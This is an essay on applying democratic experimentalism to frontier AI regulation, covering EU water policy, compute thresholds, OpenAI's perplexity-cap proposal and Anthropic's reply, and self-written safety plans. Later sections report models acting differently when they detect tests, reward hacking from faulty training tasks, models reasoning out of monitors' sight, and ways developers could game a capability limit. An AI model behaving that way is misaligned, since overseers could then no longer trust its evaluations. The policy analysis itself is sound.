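# Democratic experimentalism as a model for governing frontier AI

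## What democratic experimentalism is and where it came from

Democratic experimentalism is a theory of government and regulation that American legal scholars have developed since the late 1990s. It addresses the common problem of making rules for an activity that neither the regulator nor the firms it regulates yet understand. Under the theory, a central body sets broad goals, local bodies or firms try different ways of meeting them, peers compare the results, and the participants revise the goals and the rules. The theory's regulatory form is called experimentalist governance. Scholars have found versions of it in European water law, American food safety and the oversight of nuclear power plants, and a few have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI).

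### Uncertainty and risk

The theory depends on a particular meaning of "uncertainty". *Democratic Experimentalism* (Sabel and Simon, 2017), by two law professors at Columbia University, defines it as the inability to foresee future states of the world, let alone assign them probabilities. Their earlier article, *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State* (Sabel and Simon, 2011), takes the idea from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished uncertainty from calculable risk. An insurer faces risk. It cannot tell whose house will burn down next year, but it can use past fires to calculate about how many will and set a premium. Under uncertainty there is no such record, or the record no longer applies, and officials can only make rough estimates.

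The main American welfare programmes of the 1930s, Social Security and unemployment insurance, relied on the kind of calculation insurers make. Sabel and Simon argue that many later problems can't be calculated this way, because breakthroughs in one field keep changing conditions in distant ones. They say the result is usually social disruption and occasionally catastrophe, citing the 2008 financial crisis and climate change.

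Uncertainty in this sense also differs from a regulator's ordinary ignorance. The Legal Process school, which dominated American legal teaching after the Second World War, assumed that firms understood their industry's problems and the likely solutions, while officials did not. An agency could then learn what it needed by working with trade associations and unions. That remedy fails if the firms do not know either. Nor can a legislature give an agency exact instructions for reaching a goal that it can only describe vaguely. Experimentalists conclude that a public intervention must be partly an investigation, and that officials must reconsider it as they learn.

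In *The Uncertain Future of Administrative Law*, Kessler and Sabel (2021) disagree with the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, who argues that uncertainty turns many administrative decisions into coin flips that courts should mostly leave to a strong executive. They reply that uncertainty rarely comes as a single, isolated problem. Signs that the old approach is failing appear slowly at first and then in large numbers, and an agency can respond by organising an inquiry with firms, the public and other agencies. Even if a court cannot judge the substance of the decision, it can judge the inquiry by asking whether the agency gathered the available evidence, considered competing views and left room for dissent.

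### From Dewey to the European Union

The idea of policy as inquiry goes back to John Dewey (1859–1952), an American pragmatist philosopher. Pragmatists test ideas by their practical consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Political Philosophy* says that Dewey preferred to call his outlook "experimentalism". In 1927 he wrote that people should treat policies "as working hypotheses, not as programs to be rigidly adhered to and executed", watching their effects closely and being ready to change them. Sabel and Simon place this passage at the root of their theory. Dewey was describing a logic of method rather than laboratory work, so an "experiment" in this tradition does not require a control group or random assignment.

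This rested on Dewey's view of how people learn. They form habits and rules that sum up their experience, and these serve them well until circumstances change. If a habit has become routine by then, people keep following it until something disrupts it. Dewey wanted institutions that would make use of such disruptions. He also thought inquiry could change people's goals as well as how they pursue them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of walkers who find a giant rock in their way to the beach. They can look for another route, and they can also ask how much they still want to get there.

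Dewey said little about what such institutions would look like. As Sabel and Simon observe, most of his readers recognised only two basic kinds of organisation, markets and bureaucracies, and his proposals fitted neither. It was unclear how rules could be open to constant revision yet stable enough to rely on, or how local groups could hold real power in a large country that also needed to coordinate them.

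*A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (Dorf and Sabel, 1998) found an answer in manufacturing. Firms in fast-changing markets, first in Japan and then elsewhere, had stopped fixing their designs at the top. They surveyed the best products and methods in use, a practice called benchmarking. Separate teams then developed the parts of a product at the same time, each adjusting to changes the others proposed. When production broke down, the teams looked for the weakness in the design or process that had caused it. The information they exchanged in doing so also let each team see whether the others were performing. Dorf and Sabel call the whole arrangement "learning by monitoring".

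Their article applies it to American government. Congress would authorise and finance local experiments in fields such as welfare, vocational training and environmental protection. As a condition, the experimenters would have to declare their goals publicly, propose measures of progress and refine those measures through discussion with one another. Courts would check that the experiments stayed within the law and respected individual rights. Dorf and Sabel saw pieces of this design in community policing in Chicago, military procurement and nuclear safety, though they acknowledged that its basic unit, the local governing council, did not fully exist anywhere.

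Sabel then applied the theory to Europe with the social scientist Jonathan Zeitlin. Their *Learning from Difference* (2007) argues that the European Union came to make many of its rules in this way between roughly the mid-1980s and 2000, without any single decision to do so. In telecommunications, for example, EU rules of 2002 required a national regulator to send draft measures that could affect the single market to the other national regulators and to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and to take account of their comments. A regulator that chose not to follow a Commission recommendation on applying the rules had to explain why. Sabel and Zeitlin trace similar patterns in energy, drug authorisation, food safety, employment policy and a dozen other fields, including water, where the Water Framework Directive became their standard illustration. However, they describe how these institutions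 were meant to work, and say that the evidence did not allow a comprehensive assessment of their effectiveness.

The Brazilian philosopher and legal theorist Roberto Unger uses the name democratic experimentalism for a broader political programme. As Rustin recounts in *A Practical Utopianism*, this programme extends to production, taxes, pensions and schooling.

### The four-step cycle

The theory divides any system of regulation into a centre and a set of local units. The centre may be a national government and the local units its states, or an agency and the firms it regulates. These relations can be nested. A school district, for example, is a local unit of its state and also the centre for its own schools. *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2011) sets out the cycle in the four steps below.

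1. The centre and the local units, together with outside parties who have a stake in the matter, provisionally set framework goals and measures for judging progress towards them.
2. The local units have broad discretion to pursue the goals in their own way.
3. In return for this freedom, the local units must report regularly on their performance and take part in a peer review, which compares their results with those of units using other means to the same ends.
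4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the decision-making procedures in response to the reviews, and the cycle repeats.

In the third step, local units must report more than figures. According to Sabel and Simon, they must describe and justify their efforts to peers and superiors and show that they have considered alternatives. They must also show progress or, if there is none, a plausible change of course.

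Dorf and Sabel remark that punctual, frequent buses do nothing for commuters if they run at the wrong hours. Suppose, for example, that a city wants residents to be able to get to work by bus, and provisionally measures success by punctuality. One district concentrates on keeping to the timetable. Another asks residents about their working hours and redraws its routes. When the district managers meet to compare results, the first district's buses are more punctual but half empty, while the second district's carry more passengers. The first district has to explain the difference and may borrow its neighbour's routes. The city learns that it was measuring the wrong thing, so it replaces punctuality as the main measure with the number of residents who can reach their jobs in a reasonable time.

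### Four practices from industry

Sabel and Simon draw on what they call post-bureaucratic organisations to describe how such a system works day to day. Their leading examples are the Toyota Production System and the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme. They identify four practices in these organisations: rolling rules, root-cause analysis, peer review and performance measurement.

In a rolling rule regime, rules cover the work comprehensively, but the organisation instructs employees to depart from a rule when following it would defeat its purpose. They must announce the departure, which triggers a review. If the reviewers uphold the departure, the organisation rewrites the rule. A conventional bureaucracy would either punish the employee or ignore the departure, and would leave the rule unchanged in both cases.

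Root-cause analysis begins with an unexpected bad event, such as a death in a hospital, or with a near miss, which could have caused serious harm but did not. Investigators assume that the immediate cause is probably not the underlying one, which may lie in the design of the whole system. They therefore keep looking for the limits of the plan even after they have found the person who failed to follow it.

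In peer review within an organisation, the person who did a specific piece of work explains what she did, and colleagues question her explanation and give an evaluation. The practice rests on the belief that people on the front line know things about problems and solutions that their superiors do not, and should therefore have a formal part in changing the rules.

Performance measurement tracks compliance with the rules separately from progress towards the organisation's underlying goals, since the two can diverge. Indicators lose their value once people adapt to them, as when teachers teach to the test, so the organisation has to revise the indicators too.

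Sabel and Simon acknowledge that these practices can go wrong. Organisations that adopt them without wanting to change get only paperwork and meetings. In others, managers set targets without consulting front-line staff and use the results to punish, so employees experience the system as surveillance. Some employees also prefer a predictable routine. Reports and review meetings are therefore weak evidence that a regime is experimentalist. It is better evidence if a report has led someone to change a rule.

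### When the cycle should work, and how it differs from its neighbours

Sabel and Zeitlin name two conditions under which experimentalist governance becomes possible. The first is strategic uncertainty, in which policymakers recognise that they do not know how to achieve their declared goals and that their usual preferences, for more market or more planning, will not help them find out. The second is a distribution of power in which no single actor can impose its own solution without taking the others' views into account. When both conditions hold, parties who would otherwise bargain over who gets what have a reason to solve the problem together.

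Sabel and Zeitlin regard these conditions as quite minimal, but grant that both depend partly on what the actors perceive. An official who is sure of the answer, even wrongly, has no motive to run the cycle. Divided power can also be an obstacle. Sabel and Zeitlin note that in international regimes, too many participants with sharply different perspectives may fail to agree even on the initial goals, and one powerful player may veto every proposal but be unable to impose its own.

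Democratic experimentalism is usually contrasted with command-and-control regulation, in which the regulator decides in advance which conduct is best and penalises anything else. Experimentalist regimes keep some mandatory rules. According to Sabel and Simon, they require firms or agencies to plan, report and accept monitoring, and often to reach a minimum level of performance. Many of the other rules are presumptive, following the principle known in the EU as "comply or explain".

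Critics often object that this is "soft law", meaning rules of conduct without binding force. Sabel and Zeitlin accept that peer review on its own could fail because participants might ignore the recommendations, take part only superficially or present misleading information to look good. But they answer that peer review is seldom used alone. Some regimes back it with a penalty default, an outcome so unattractive to all parties that they prefer to cooperate in finding a better one. Sabel and Simon also call the soft-law label misleading, since schools, nuclear plants and food processors can all face closure under experimentalist regimes if they persistently fail mandatory standards. The distinctive purpose of these penalties is to make people investigate and share information, so they fall more readily on a firm that fails to make a plan or report its results than on one that causes harm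 unintentionally under a vague standard.

Besides many states trying many laws, experimentalism needs a centre that collects the results and obliges the states to discuss them. Dorf and Sabel hold that localities in isolation cannot explore or evaluate even the most promising solutions to their own problems. A state that has tried only one approach has nothing to compare it with, and may spend years on something its neighbour has already found does not work. Because the design needs a centre, Sabel and Simon reject "decentralization" as a name for it.

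Critics doubt that officials can combine so much local discretion with real accountability, and Sabel and Simon concede that only practice can settle the question. In 2011 they did not claim that any existing experimentalist regime had proved better than the alternatives. They were optimistic because they thought the structure of these regimes suited the kind of problem they address. That is a reason to try the approach on a new problem of the same kind, but a much weaker reason to expect it to succeed.

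### Frontier AI and two doubts

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them. The EU's AI Act imposes duties in advance, especially on high-risk systems. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) contrasts this approach with the American reliance on sectoral rules, voluntary standards and liability after the fact. Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for assessing and limiting severe risks.

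Governing frontier AI involves uncertainty in the experimentalists' sense. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, argues that the United States has no reliable way to measure the risk from frontier AI and no agreed process for acting on it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks emerges slowly, so governments may act too late, or act early and badly.

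The founding works of experimentalism concern other fields, so most of what we can conclude from them about frontier AI is inference. A later exception is *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (2025) by the political scientist Ben Crum, which argues that experimentalist governance explains the AI Act's influence abroad better than the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become global standards. Crum studies how the EU relates to other jurisdictions, which leaves open whether the experimentalist cycle can control what a frontier developer does.

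There are two doubts about applying democratic experimentalism directly to frontier AI, and one is speed. In each round, local units have to try something, wait for results and submit them for comparison before anyone revises the rules. This creates a review lag between a change in AI capabilities and the revised rule taking effect. If capabilities change again within that time, each revision will deal with models that developers have already replaced.

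The other doubt is irreversibility. A working hypothesis is useful because people can abandon it when it fails, but some errors with AI may cause harm that no later rule change can undo. Kessler and Sabel discuss this problem in general terms. They write that action and inquiry can proceed together without loss when decisions are reversible and information is easy to get, but that in practice information is hard to get and decisions can become urgent and irreversible. They recommend "measured action", in which each step should inform the next, along with monitoring that shows when to wait and when to act decisively. Sabel and Simon do count two dangerous technologies, aviation and nuclear power, among the theory's models. But those industries learn a great deal from near misses, and the method has much less to offer if the first serious failure comes without a near miss before it.

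## Setting broad goals and measuring progress

The experimentalist cycle starts with a framework goal that must be open to revision. Participants must share this goal, because units pursuing different ends learn little from comparing results. Measures of progress should describe results rather than methods, so that people can compare units that work in different ways. If the EU measured progress on cleaning rivers by counting new sewage plants, a country that cleaned its rivers by cutting fertiliser use would look like a failure.

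### Good water status

Sabel and Zeitlin's standard example of a broad goal is "good water status", from the EU's Water Framework Directive of 2000. The directive required member states to bring their rivers, lakes, coastal waters and groundwater to good status by 2015. They could extend the deadline to 2021 or 2027 under stated conditions, and beyond 2027 only where natural conditions slow recovery.

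A river or lake reaches good status if both its chemical and its ecological status are good. Chemical status depends on whether listed pollutants stay below EU-wide limits. Ecological status is harder to define. The directive counts it as good if the plants, fish and invertebrates differ only slightly from those that would live there with little or no human disturbance. An Alpine stream and a shallow Baltic lake support different species, so no single list of species could define good status for both.

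In 2001 the member states, Norway and the European Commission agreed on a Common Implementation Strategy to work out what the directive's terms meant in practice. National water directors oversaw working groups of officials, scientists and interest groups. These working groups wrote non-binding guidance and tested it in pilot river basins.

Each country kept its own methods for sampling and scoring aquatic life, but had to express the result as a ratio between what biologists observed and what they would expect in undisturbed water of the same type. If an undisturbed stream would contain 40 families of invertebrates and a sample contains 28, the ratio is 0.7. A lenient country might call that good and a strict one only moderate. Countries with similar waters therefore compared their methods and class boundaries, an exercise called intercalibration, and adjusted boundaries that differed too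 much, so that "good" would mean a similar condition in each country. The Commission then made the agreed boundaries binding, beginning in 2008 and adding to them in later decisions.

### Missed targets

The results are poor. In *Europe's state of water 2024*, the European Environment Agency found that 37% of surface water bodies had good or high ecological status and 29% had good chemical status, based on data up to 2021. Its 2018 assessment put the ecological figure at about 40%. Most waters therefore missed the 2015 deadline, and the agency did not expect the EU to meet the 2027 one. Groundwater did better, with 77% in good chemical status.

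Part of the shortfall comes from how the directive combines its measures. Under its "one out, all out" rule, the worst-scoring element determines the overall class, so a river can improve without changing the headline figure. A river whose fish and plants recover still fails if its invertebrates do not. A few persistent pollutants, chiefly mercury and brominated flame retardants, account for most of the chemical failures, and they will stay in the water for decades whatever governments do now.

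The European Commission's 2019 evaluation concluded that the legislation was not deficient and that the delay came largely from too little funding, slow implementation, and farming, energy and transport policies that ignored water. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about deepening the river Weser in Germany, that the directive requires authorities to refuse a project that would lower the status of a water body, unless an exemption applies. A fall of one class in a single quality element counts as lowering the status, even if the overall class stays the same.

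But some of the directive's weaknesses came from its design rather than its enforcement. Its drafters knew that farming was a main source of pollution, yet they left farm subsidies to other EU policies and gave governments generous grounds for postponement. The record supports the measurement step, because without intercalibration nobody could say with confidence that 37% of waters meet a common standard. Whether clear measures and repeated planning are enough to produce improvement remains unproven, and the figures cannot settle whether the directive helped, because nobody can observe how European waters would have fared without it.

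### Two definitions of severe AI risk

Frontier AI has no goal comparable to good water status. The laws name a harm to avoid but do not describe a safe model.

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the definition changes as those models improve. The Code of Practice specifies four systemic risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

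California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

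The Californian definition is easier to apply after the event, but it leaves out a hundred separate incidents with 40 victims each, as well as gradual damage to elections or civil rights. The European definition can cover these but sets no threshold for when a risk becomes systemic.

Neither definition yields a usable measure of progress. If regulators judged safety by whether a catastrophe had happened, nearly every developer would score zero, and regulators could not tell careful developers from lucky ones. Even a decade without a catastrophe would rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only annual risks above roughly 26%, because at that level of risk ten years would still pass without one about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). This calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, although developers replace their models several times a year.

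Regulators therefore need a measure that changes before harm occurs, and most candidates measure what a model can do. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. A five-point gain on a benchmark may be a large advance at one end of the scale and a trivial one at the other. This is a serious problem for measuring how fast AI is improving. It matters less for a legal limit, which can use a scale with unequal steps, like Europe's water classes, as long as the ranking is reliable and the boundary is agreed.

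### Training compute as a legal trigger

For now, both laws identify the models that need attention by the number of operations, such as single additions or multiplications, used to train them. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

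A major practical advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25 operations. That model would fall under the European presumption but outside the Californian definition.

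The weakness of compute as a measure of capability is that it only tracks what goes into a model. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws largely assumed that models improve through ever larger pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, just as companies were turning to other methods. The research group Epoch AI calls compute an increasingly unreliable proxy for capability and recommends that policymakers reassess it periodically. However, it also sees advantages in compute rules that many alternatives lack.

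The most direct evidence of the problem came in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them far fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, gives Kaplan's explanation that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. He expects that a developer could remain at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a training run. Compute would still matter a great deal, but companies would use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

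The word "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more, as one reader pointed out in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). If they did, the legal effect would be limited. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so one model above 10^26 keeps such a company covered. But the report due at each release depends on the individual model, so a highly capable model below 10^26 could be released without one.

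According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a compute threshold of 10^25 for large developers. That would cover more of today's models, but if algorithms keep improving, developers will eventually reach the same capabilities below the new threshold too. It would also cover weaker models that used compute inefficiently. In September 2026, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) instead called for mandatory federal rules based on capabilities, which someone would have to measure.

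### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually followed, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", or "pretraining loss" when they measure it at the end of pretraining.

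In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards, saying that modern AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor of text (Pachocki, 2026). He also published scores for OpenAI's own models. Their log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and had reached 0.732 in an unreleased model by November 2026. According to 机器之心's summary, he favours perplexity because it captures a wide range of abilities in one number, does not max out as ordinary benchmarks do, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for successful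 answers and actions and may bring its own risks.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman broadened this into a proposal for "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where that limit would lie, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, takes the proposal to mean no limits at all.

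As a framework goal, OpenAI's proposal has a stated purpose, a provisional measure and limits that can change. Goals in experimentalist governance normally start out vague, as "good water status" did in 2000. But the proposal as yet has none of the deadlines, compulsory plans or procedures for agreeing on the boundaries that came with the water directive.

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes OpenAI's disclosure, publishes Anthropic's own loss figures in return and agrees that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. He accepts loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

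The first is that pretraining loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
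| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Loss therefore does not correctly rank models by capability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) interprets OpenAI's curve similarly, finding little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

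A cap on perplexity could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov regards as far from certain, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Developers would also have more reason to work on methods the cap didn't restrict.

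Kaplan also objects that, because of this incentive, a cap could make models less safe. Developers might take smaller pretrained models and apply much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score by improper means. Anthropic runs thousands of these training tasks, and Kaplan links some recently reported incidents to faulty tasks. As evidence that stronger pretraining helps, he compares four Claude models that went through the later training stages together. In automated audits, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, received a misalignment score of 3.19, where lower is better. The larger models scored lower, down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

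This is weaker evidence than the table above. It covers four models from one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour in the audit. On the other side, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out the reasoning that human monitors rely on. Kaplan accepts this finding but answers that the models used as monitors will improve too.

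Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers could easily manipulate the measure.

### What happens when firms are judged by a measure

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Teaching to the test is a familiar case of Goodhart's law, in which teachers want high scores. A cap on capability instead gives a developer a reason to make its model look weaker than it is.

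A developer can easily make a model appear less capable when capability is measured by perplexity. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ordinary technical choices that would worsen a model's measured loss without harming the finished product. A developer could change how it reduces the learning rate near the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Each choice might have a legitimate engineering reason, so the developer need not intend to cheat. Customers never see the pretraining loss, so they would not complain. To lower its score on a broad capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, and an auditor is more likely to catch a false report than one of these technical choices.

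Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer could game a perplexity limit. The developer could build a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. An auditor would notice this at once, but detecting subtler versions would require reading the training code and data and trying to draw out hidden abilities. In some cases, such as a switch from predicting one token at a time to predicting several, it may be unclear whether the developer is gaming the measure.

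They also warn that a cap would let companies keep discovering better algorithms that they could not yet use. If the cap were lifted or a company broke it, capabilities could jump. They still think the proposal would be good if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though less good than some alternatives. They expect others to notice egregious gaming and amend the standard, which is also the experimentalist answer to Goodhart's law. That answer depends on the gaming being visible and on how quickly the standard is amended.

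A model that detects a test may behave differently during it, so the measure can mislead even if the developer is honest, as Kaplan's caveat about Fable 5.2 illustrates. This form of distortion has no parallel in water policy, since sampling a river does not change its chemistry.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A model with a loss of 0.237 at Anthropic is not three times as good as one with a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI. Larsen and colleagues believe that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. That would be a small version of Europe's intercalibration exercise, although the water scientists had an undisturbed river as a common reference.

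Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability index measured once all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report related figures, including how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents.

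Several measures would be harder for a developer to distort than one, but somebody would have to decide how to combine them. Under a rule like the water directive's, in which the worst result sets the overall rating, one noisy test could halt a safe model. If the scores were averaged, a developer could offset poor results on monitoring with a low capability score, even though a model that evades its monitors is dangerous at a lower level of capability than one that doesn't.

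## Letting companies write their own safety plans

Neither the EU nor California tells a developer how to combine such measures. Both require the developer to write and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. In this version of the experimentalist cycle, the local unit is a firm. The law sets the goal, the firm chooses the means, and a regulator judges the plan and how the firm carries it out.

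### Why a regulator would let firms write the plan

An inspector who visits an oil refinery twice a year will never know its pipes and valves as well as the engineers who run it. Scott, a legal scholar, writes that regulated firms hold most of the capacity to meet regulatory aims. If each firm has to identify its own hazards and set its own controls, its safety plan can fit the design of its plant, and it can improve a control without waiting for a new statute. Scholars call this meta-regulation, because the state regulates how firms regulate themselves.

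That argument assumes the firm understands its hazards. *Regulation under uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2018) starts from industries in which firms may not. Producers now buy complex subsystems from independent suppliers, and together these firms can create a danger that none of them intended or noticed. A plan is still useful then, mainly because writing it forces the firm to search for hazards.

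Requiring a firm to search for risks achieves little if the firm profits from finding none. The regulator must also understand the firm's safety plan well enough to reject it, and be able to tell that it is failing before a disaster happens.

### Offshore oil in Norway

Sabel and his co-authors studied the Norwegian offshore oil and gas industry. In 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed oil workers, capsized in the North Sea, killing 123 people. Over the following years Norway replaced much of its detailed rulebook with a duty of "internal control". An operator must analyse what could go wrong, decide how much risk of a major accident it will accept, and document how it will stay within that limit. Official guidelines name industry standards that satisfy the regulations, but a company may use another method if it can show that it is at least as safe. The regulator,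 known at the time of the study as the Petroleum Safety Authority, audits the company's management as well as its equipment.

For Sabel and colleagues, a safety plan is not enough, because any search for hazards will miss some. The regulator therefore also presses companies to report near misses, trace their causes, warn others and change the design of the next installation.

Norway has a good offshore safety record, but it is unclear how much of this is due to letting companies write their own safety plans. No accident in the industry since the Alexander L. Kielland platform capsized in 1980 has killed as many people, but such disasters are rare enough that a weaker regime might also have avoided one. In 2010 the oil company Statoil lost control of a well at its Gullfaks C platform, and the regulator concluded that only chance had prevented a major accident. In 2019 Norway's Auditor General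 criticised the regulator for being slow to use its stronger powers when companies left known faults uncorrected.

### Banks before 2008

Banking regulators also relied on firms' own risk management, with much worse results. Under Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, a large bank could ask for permission to estimate its credit risk with its own models. The estimate determined how much capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, the bank had to hold:

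minimum capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

Under the previous agreement, an ordinary mortgage had a fixed risk weight of 50%, so £100 million of mortgages required £4 million of capital. If a bank's own model produced a weight of 15%, the requirement fell to £1.2 million.

The British mortgage lender Northern Rock received this permission at the end of June 2007 and soon announced a higher dividend. Eleven weeks after the approval, its customers were queuing to withdraw their savings. The model estimated losses from borrowers who failed to repay, but Northern Rock collapsed because it depended on borrowing from financial markets that had stopped lending, a danger the model did not cover.

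The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran a voluntary programme, Consolidated Supervised Entities, that let the five largest investment banks calculate their capital with their own models. By the time the SEC closed it in September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell themselves to larger banks, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had moved under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC's inspector general found that staff had noticed Bear Stearns's high debt and its concentration in mortgage securities but done nothing to limit either.

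*Paradoxes and failures*, the legal scholar Julia Black's 2012 study of the financial crisis, examines meta-regulation and three other techniques that advocates had praised as flexible and responsive. Black finds that in practice the techniques could be out of touch or indulgent, and that they concentrated on systems an auditor could check. A bank could have all the right committees and documents and still misjudge its mortgages. *New Governance in the Teeth of Human Frailty* (Ford 2009) uses Basel II and the SEC programme as cases to ask whether such methods can replace conventional regulation or only complement it.

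Stricter rules might not have saved the banks. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, observes that detailed rules did not do much better in the crisis. *The governance of financial regulation* (2010), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, blames regulators' unwillingness to adapt rather than a lack of power or information. It argues that senior officials kept destabilising policies in place after learning the consequences.

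The two industries differed most in what a firm gained by underestimating risk. An oil company can save money that way, but it may lose the platform, and its workers, who would be the first to die, elect safety representatives with a legal right to stop dangerous work. Basel II rewarded a bank directly for a low estimate, and its managers could collect bonuses years before the losses arrived. Oil wells also produce frequent warning signs, such as gas leaks and pressure surges, whereas banks had built their models on years when house prices rose and few loans went bad. *Lessons from the financial 'accident'* (Sparrow, 2009) contrasts finance with civil aviation, where further progress depends on studying the precursors of accidents, and then the precursors of those precursors.

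AI developers' incentives are closer to those of the banks. Developers run most of the tests themselves, and a reassuring result lets them release a profitable model sooner.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to write a framework that explains how it will assess and limit each systemic risk, at what points it will test a model, and who in the company is responsible. For each risk, the developer normally defines measurable tiers of dangerous capability. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can already do. The developer must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier and say which safeguards it will then need.

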